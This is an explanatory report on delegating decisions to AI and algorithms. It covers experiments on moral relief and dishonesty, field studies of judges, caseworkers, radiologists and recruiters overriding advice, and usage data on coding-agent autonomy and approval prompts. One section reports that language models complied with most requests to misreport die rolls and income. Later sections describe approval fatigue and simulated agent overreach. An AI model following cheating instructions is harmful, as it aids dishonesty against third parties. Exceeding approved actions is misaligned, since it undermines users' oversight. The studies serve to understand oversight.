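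Tontrup and Sprigman found that people with a generous disposition were more likely to choose to involve ChatGPT, as were people who thought it bore more of the responsibility. This makes it less likely that the people who involved it were more selfish to begin with. It also fits the relief explanation well, because generous people have more guilt to avoid when they keep money for themselves.

It is less clear that a machine offers more relief than another person would. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which people shared a decision about dividing money with either a human or a computer. Participants' feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ significantly between the two.

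The same person can have both motives, but they affect calibrated trust differently. People who delegate because they trust a system have a reason to stop when it performs badly, whereas people who delegate to escape a decision have a reason to avoid finding out how it performs. In the donation experiment, delegating meant giving up that information.

The donation was worth $7 at most, and the choice never affected participants' own pay. Larger stakes could strengthen either motive. A decision about a relative's life support would give people much more reason to escape the burden of choosing, but also much more reason to ask whether the AI was any good.

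### Dishonesty through vague instructions

Delegation can also make it easier for people to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other groups instructed a machine to report them.

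| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Participants reported them | 95% |
| Participants set a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Participants picked training data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About 50% |
| Participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

To cheat with rules, a person has to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, they can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating easier because people can avoid admitting to themselves what they asked for.

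Careless use of the dial cannot explain the whole result. The dial had seven settings, so if people had set it at random, about 14% would have chosen full accuracy, which is close to the observed share. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. That is at least 28% of everyone who used it, or twice what random settings would produce.

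In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. Those who delegated were about as honest as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whatever the method. So people did not seem to choose a machine to cheat, though many took advantage of a vague method once they were using it.

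With language models, people can give a machine the same written instructions they would give a person. In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent to report die rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the experiment found no evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than the human. In a similar experiment, the agents reported people's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. People wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

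The agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives these rates of compliance:

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Many human agents refused even though they would have earned a bonus for complying. In a further test with die rolls, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are not estimates for current agents.

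Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to restrain.

A company that replaces clerks with AI agents may therefore lose an unwritten safeguard, which is that some clerks will refuse to cheat. The company can try explicit prohibitions instead, but somebody has to think of each kind of cheating in advance.

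The sums were tiny here too, with about 25 cents to gain from lying about every roll. A larger reward might tempt more people, but a real tax return also carries the risk of an audit. After trying the die-roll task themselves and through both kinds of agent, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### Judging the person who delegated

Whether handing a decision to a machine spares someone blame depends partly on how other people judge that choice. Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, found that people hesitated to give a machine a task that affected someone else, and that impartial observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained this, so Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people may simply be averse to using machines in moral matters.

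Feier and colleagues, including Gogoll and Uhl, then had the affected people do the judging. Their 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles and decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was a person in one group and a machine in the other. The researchers matched the machine's error rate to that of the participants in the room and showed participants how well their possible delegate performed.

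The person whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each possible outcome before learning which had occurred. On average they raised the pay in every case, even after a failure:

| Outcome | Available delegate | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | Machine | €0.85 | €1.30 |
| Failure | Person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
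| Success | Machine | €2.38 | €2.70 |
| Success | Person | €2.03 | €2.09 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine did significantly better than people who had used their own answers. Delegating to a person brought no significant advantage. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people escape punishment.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They did not test whether the 45-cent advantage with a machine was significantly larger than the 10-cent advantage with a person, and in samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Delegating to a machine also brought 32 cents more after a success. That difference was not significant, but it may mean that participants slightly favoured using the machine whatever the outcome.

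The deciders did not appear to be looking for someone or something to blame. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of mistakes people thought they had made did predict delegation. The puzzles had right answers, so people could sensibly consider who was more likely to find them. The donation choice had no right answer to guide them, which may be why a wish to avoid responsibility could influence people more there.

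Observers may be less forgiving when an AI makes a selfish decision for someone. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people considered an unfair division of money even less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a human made it. Unlike a failed puzzle, which is an honest mistake, an unfair division benefits the person who delegated the decision. If people care about that difference, delegating to an AI would reduce blame for incompetence more than it reduces blame for greed.

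People who delegate can also lose credit. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving credit*, found that people earn larger rewards when they make a fair decision themselves than when a human delegate makes it. Feier and colleagues found that people lost no credit for success with either kind of delegate. A manager who could avoid blame for bad results and keep the credit for good ones would have a strong incentive to delegate, even to an unreliable system.

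In a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian, cited by Hüholt and Szech, people assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. A manager who sincerely blames the software may therefore find that colleagues disagree.

In Feier's experiment, participants never met the same person twice. At work, people deal with the same colleagues repeatedly, so an excuse may become less convincing each time it is used. The first time a program makes a bad decision, its user can plausibly say that nobody saw it coming, but by the tenth time, colleagues will ask why the user still relies on it.

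### When one's own earnings are at stake

People affected by someone else's decision have no decision of their own to escape, so relief from responsibility cannot explain what they prefer. In an experiment in early 2020, students earned money in pairs by moving sliders on a screen. A random draw doubled one partner's earnings, which left room for argument over how to divide the total. The computer had drawn one rule for dividing it from those proposed by other participants. The students didn't know which rule it was, but they could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply it.

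In the first experiment, the choice was between an algorithm that always applied the rule and a human who could replace the rule after seeing what each partner had earned. In the second, the human would lose their entire €10 payment for replacing it.

| Students' choice | Human free to change the rule (60 students) | Human penalised for changing the rule (58 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 55% | 14% |
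| Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| No preference | 27% | 67% |

Students clearly preferred the human only when the human had discretion. When the human had a strong reason to follow the rule mechanically, most students wouldn't pay 10 cents to choose either the human or the machine. This suggests that they valued the possibility of an exception, and it counts against the idea that people simply dislike machines in moral matters.

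The students had paid for flexibility, but few received it. Only 4 of the 20 humans with full discretion changed the rule, and all 4 went back to the rule they had originally proposed instead of responding afresh to the student's case.

*Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports another experiment, in which a majority chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute their income. The 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (a reasoning puzzle). They were then matched in pairs and chose who should redistribute the tokens. The human option was an uninvolved participant told only to be fair.

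Chugunova and Luhan found that participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. They had expected people to choose it mainly as protection against bias. To test this, they told some participants which of two paintings the human and both members of the pair preferred, because even a shared taste in paintings can lead people to favour their own group. This information made no difference, and participants preferred the algorithm just as often whether the human might have favoured them or their partner.

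The two experiments probably conflict largely because their algorithms differed. The algorithm in the slider experiment applied a single unknown rule in all circumstances. Chugunova and Luhan told participants that theirs followed what several hundred people had considered fair for the same tasks, so participants who chose it may have preferred the judgement of a crowd to that of one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that fear of an eccentric individual explains the result, because people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm. But risk aversion measures that fear only indirectly.

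Participants were nevertheless slightly more satisfied with the humans' decisions, even after the researchers controlled for how the money was divided. They reacted worst to decisions that fitted no recognisable principle of fairness, such as equalising what people had earned by effort while leaving winnings from luck untouched. Of the algorithm's decisions, 13% were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the humans'. The algorithm drew separately from the survey answers for each type of token, so it could combine parts of incompatible views.

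Participants made six choices, each with a new partner, and saw the results only after the last one. Unlike someone who deals with the same tax office or employer every year, they could not see how the algorithm divided the money and then change their minds about using it.

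## Field studies of judges, caseworkers, doctors and recruiters

A bail judge may see advice from the same program in thousands of cases. Judges, caseworkers, doctors and recruiters who receive such advice usually still make the final decision. Researchers call a decision that replaces the system's recommendation an override. Court and company records often show who followed the advice and who overrode it, but rarely what would have happened if the professional had done the opposite.

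### Comparing judges with an algorithm when outcomes are missing

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated how much an algorithm could have improved bail decisions in New York. In one simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. The simulation included no overrides, so the figure is an estimate of what a court could gain if judges always followed the algorithm.

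Any such estimate must account for the fact that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers cannot assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same criminal record, because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city whose judges had received algorithmic risk scores since the mid-2000s. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the jailed defendants would have broken the rules if released or that none would.

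To narrow this range, the researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random, which gives each judge a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low risk score, so their cases show how that whole group behaves, including the people a stricter judge would have jailed. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers extrapolate. For example, if judges who release 80% of a group see 12% of the people they release miss court or get arrested again, and judges who release 90% see 13%, extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group.

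They then calculated, for each judge:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Using the same release rate removes the kind of disagreement that Judge Adams and Judge Brown had earlier. Judge Brown is more lenient, so his decisions will probably lead to more missed court dates. But the formula compares him with an algorithm that releases just as many people, so he scores worse only if he chooses the wrong people to release.

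### Most overrides make predictions worse

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

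The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. They then jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

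The court cannot fix this by letting only the best judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. It can be fairly confident that about six of its 62 judges beat the algorithm, but it cannot tell which six.

These judges also had little opportunity to gather information beyond what the algorithm used. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report did contain facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, but judges who question defendants at length might have more to add.

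*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) reached a similar result with a different method. It examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test's introduction stayed about 25% longer, a valuable gain in jobs where the median worker left after 99 days.

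Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone rated lower than an applicant who wasn't hired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. If two applicants rated green and two rated yellow apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the exception rate is one out of a possible four, or 25%. The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6–7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location.

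The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. But the pattern held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. In cases where a manager hired a red applicant first and the passed-over greens or yellows later, the greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. The available output data, which covered a quarter of workers, showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

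In another study of New York bail judges, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% make systematic errors in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is compatible with the 90% figure from the other city because 20% is a minimum, and because a judge whose errors are random can still do worse than an algorithm.

### Overrides that express another value

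Misconduct is a fair measure of bail overrides in the mid-Atlantic city because the law there directs judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, judges also consider how much punishment the person deserves, so an override may reflect a different value even if the judge accepts the prediction.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If the score was low enough, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Even so, defendants who scored just low enough to receive one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise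 much alike, so the recommendation probably caused these differences.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants who were eligible for a risk score with those who were not, before and after the change. The scores shifted jail and prison time from low-risk to high-risk defendants, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that crime is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, a score could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Another reason is that judges have long treated youth as grounds for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame, even though youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending.

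| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old despite a high risk score may fully agree that he is likely to reoffend. In court records, this override looks the same as one by a judge who thinks the score is wrong, but a more accurate score might lead only the second judge to decide differently.

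Stevenson and Doleac argue that studies such as Kleinberg's may have overestimated judges' prediction errors, since bail judges may also be reluctant to jail teenagers. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they analysed defendants separately by age, race and severity of the charge. Leniency to the young is therefore unlikely to explain their main finding, although judges could still be acting on values unrelated to these categories.

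In the 2024 version of the Virginia study, simulations suggest that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young defendants. Whether to accept that tradeoff is a value judgment, and anyone who requires judges to follow the score makes that judgment for them.

### Catching a wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused a tool to show child-welfare hotline workers some wrong risk scores, which researchers would not be allowed to do deliberately. The workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to score each call from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call. The scores were wrong because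 the fault replaced some of the tool's inputs with zeros.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory and overrode the label on the other 34%. When the label was wrong, they overrode it 43% of the time. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

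The workers may not have noticed any error. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so a worker who never read the score could have produced the same pattern. But workers as a group did use the scores. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the score the model should have displayed, and that intended score may also have been wrong about the child. Investigations provide a separate check. In the same 11–15 range, investigators accepted for services more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls the workers closed, so any mistakes there can't be observed, just as nobody can observe what a jailed defendant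 would have done if released.

These results are more favourable to human judgement than those from bail, but the two studies used different standards. The call workers partly made up for a broken tool, while the judges had to improve on a working one, and workers could do the first without being able to do the second. The call workers also had the original data and had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

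### Why radiologists gain little from AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The paper identifies the mistakes behind this result, but because the study was an experiment, it doesn't show how often radiologists override AI in everyday practice.

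The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated those predictions as independent of their own information. Suppose a radiologist considers a disease as likely as not until she sees a shadow on the scan, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI also estimates 80%. If its evidence were independent of hers, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the probability should stay at 80%. If she counts the shadow twice, she becomes too confident when the AI agrees with her. She also learns too little from the AI when it detects something she missed, because she generally gives it too little weight.

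Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. Invented figures for 100 scans show how this can beat joint work:

| Scans | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 where the AI is confident | 95% right | 90% right | 92% right |
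| 40 where it is not | 70% right | 85% right | 82% right |

The radiologist gets 88 of the 100 scans right with or without the AI's help. If the AI reads the first 60 alone and the radiologist reads the other 40 without seeing its predictions, they get 91 right. This resembles learning to defer, described earlier, except that the design also hides the AI's predictions from the radiologist.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar had also called for a clear separation of roles. Rajpurkar co-wrote the paper on the experiment, so this is not independent support. Separation would also become less attractive if radiologists were trained to combine the two sources of information properly.

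### Detection rates after doctors get used to AI

Dividing work between doctors and AI assumes that doctors will stay as good at the cases they keep. Four endoscopy centres in Poland tested this assumption when they introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system helps doctors spot polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. According to The Hospitalist, the centres then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI.

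*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so its size is very uncertain.

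The study has no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so it cannot rule out other changes between the two periods, such as in the doctors' workload or the patients' health. The association with AI remained after statistical adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded causes.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have paid less attention when the AI was off, since three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over years. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. Doctors who had only become less attentive might recover quickly if a hospital withdrew the system, without the retraining that lost skill would require. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told the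 magazine that the finding needs confirmation and that there is no established remedy.

Patients may still be better off overall, because AI helps while doctors are using it. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials that found colonoscopies with AI reveal more polyps. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 33% of examinations with AI, and their rate without it really has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. A clinic would then need to use AI in about 57% of examinations to find as many adenomas as before. Using it in only half would leave patients worse off than never introducing it, so a partial introduction isn't necessarily the safe choice.

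### Handing over the interview but not the decision

An employer can delegate gathering information about applicants to AI and leave the hiring decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. In every case, a human recruiter made the decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test.

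Applicants interviewed by the AI received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a person, although recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay employed for at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel report in their 2026 revision that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

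The AI covered more topics on average and conducted more consistent interviews, which may have given recruiters better information. But recruiters in the AI condition also assessed interviews they had not conducted, while those in the human condition assessed their own. Part of the gain might come from having someone other than the interviewer make the assessment, which a firm could arrange with two recruiters. Testing this would require another group in which one recruiter interviews and a different one decides.

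When applicants had a choice, 78% chose to be interviewed by the AI. They knew that a human would make the decision, whereas people in the surveys had objected to machines making decisions about them. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as a possible reason for the choice. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, so some may have hoped for an easier interview. Applicants may also have expected fairer treatment. In a survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person.

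About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. According to eWeek, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. This offsets some of the time saved.

People whom an AI rejects also seem to care about human involvement. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation if a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. But this doesn't show that the review was any good. If managers merely confirm the AI's decisions, applicants will feel fairly treated but have no real chance of a correction.

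### When professionals resist advice and when they defer

Override rates vary a great deal with what the system recommends:

| Decision | Recommendation | Share overridden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Avoid jail or prison | More than half |
| Child welfare, Allegheny County | Investigate | 34% |

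Professionals may resist advice most when it goes against their usual practice. The bail judges released 83% of all defendants, so a recommendation to detain went against what they usually did. The effort of overriding probably matters too, since the call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to do it. But four rates from three places are weak evidence for any general rule.

A low override rate is also weak evidence that people rely on a system, because a judge who accepts a recommendation to release someone might have done the same without it. Comparing similar cases with different advice is more informative. In Kentucky, judges received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay's *Who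 decides?* (2025) explains that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same.

Albright's results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can defend the release more easily if it followed official advice. Something similar may have happened in Virginia, which also introduced a risk score for sex offenders. The score could only justify longer sentences, but sentences for this group became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency.

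Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges had no obvious reason to think the algorithm was more accurate in those weeks, so this looks more like self-protection than trust.

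The clearest case of excessive deference comes from immigration detention. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised US officers on whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override that recommendation. Supervisors offset part of that increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. The officers kept their formal authority, but whoever changed the tool had gained much of the real authority over whom to detain.

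These records cannot show why an officer followed the tool's recommendations. One officer may have believed them, while another thought they were wrong but expected a supervisor to overrule any release. Evidence of the tool's errors might change the first officer's decisions, but the second already knows about the errors and needs a supervisor who will let officers override the tool.

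## Usage records: how much freedom people give AI agents

Records of what AI agents do show that somebody approved an action but not why, as with the immigration officers' records. But the agent records cover far more decisions than court files. Most come from software development, where an agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

Before such an agent acts, it can display an approval prompt, a message that describes the action and waits for the user to answer yes or no. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Under automatic approval, the user tells the agent in advance not to ask, and it acts while the user watches or does something else. Some tools combine the two. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where, by default, the agent edits files in the user's project without asking but needs approval to submit a computing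 job. It also needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a file there might control the agent's permissions.

### What Anthropic's logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, its coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is its API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's Claude models. In the API data, Anthropic analysed only single tool calls, which are individual actions such as running a command or sending a message.

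| Measure | Starting point | End point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
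| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (most complex tasks) |

A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns take less than about 45 seconds. The table shows growth only in the longest one in a thousand turns, and these had become somewhat shorter again by mid-February. The number of users doubled in the weeks before that, so new users with different kinds of work may partly explain the decline.

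Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model. It also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate assumes a 50% success rate, and a programmer who watches an agent that fails half the time at such tasks is not obviously giving it too little freedom.

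Claude judged whether a person was involved in each API tool call. It sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures are upper limits. Approving every step becomes less practical as a task gets longer, which may be why involvement is lower on complex tasks.

In the sample of just under a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions, although some may have been simulations. Later Anthropic data suggest that a typical Claude Code session includes about 40 actions. If 0.8% of those were irreversible and they were spread randomly across sessions, about 27% of sessions would include at least one.

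Nearly half of the tool calls were for software development. Programmers can test code and undo most changes, so the figures are a poor guide to how much freedom a lawyer or a nurse would give an agent.

### Do experienced users monitor more?

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to watching the agent so they can step in. Under that interpretation, the agent would be moving from acting with approval to acting under supervision.

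The interpretation depends on whether the people who stopped approving actions are also the ones who interrupt. We can't tell from the published rates, which combine all users with the same amount of experience. Suppose 40 of 100 experienced users approve everything automatically and never look, while the other 60 read every prompt and interrupt 15% of their turns. The overall interruption rate would be 9%, as in the real data, but nobody would be monitoring the agents that run with automatic approval.

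The rise in automatic approval could also occur because people who don't use it are more likely to leave. Suppose 20 of 100 new users turn it on immediately and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the tool, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. The users with 750 sessions are certainly unusual. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so these users averaged about five sessions a day.

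Default settings also matter, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and users who had always wanted automatic approval had to change the setting first. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

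*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about agents from several companies. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which supports Anthropic's interpretation, but other answers count against it. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast.

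The survey also suggests that how much freedom agents get depends more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. If people gave agents freedom according to how well they do each kind of work, the activity would probably matter more. Some of this matching could still be in the other 70% of the variation, which includes differences in how each developer treats different activities. Wu and colleagues also cite a survey of 448 developers at Microsoft, who would accept less AI autonomy in work where they were responsible for the outcome.

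People can give an agent more freedom because they know the subject well, as well as out of carelessness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. A prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. An expert here is someone who knows the subject of the task, such as an accountant who can state exactly which rules a program must enforce. Sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise had success confirmed by evidence, such as passing tests, 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who writes clearly may score well on both.

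In the same sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer can therefore leave most of the execution to the agent and still choose the goal.

Some of the restraint comes from the agent. In the February data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This resembles learning to defer, and like that method, it works less well when the system is confident but wrong.

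### What an approval is worth

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the actions were probably safe. A better clue is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People do refuse proposals, at least when they can easily compare what the agent says it will do with what they want.

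To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and gave them coding work. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer whose own database was at risk.

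People seem to catch more when bad requests are common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went too far. Those who approved each action blocked about 60% of those seven. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the earlier point that frequent failures keep people alert in a laboratory. Participants who first set their own rules for what the agent could do blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, although that group had only 16 people.

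The review threshold derived earlier depends on the catch rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a dangerous action and each prompt takes ten seconds to answer. At a catch rate of 13.6%, users spend about 20 hours answering prompts for every dangerous action they stop, compared with about 56 hours at 5%.

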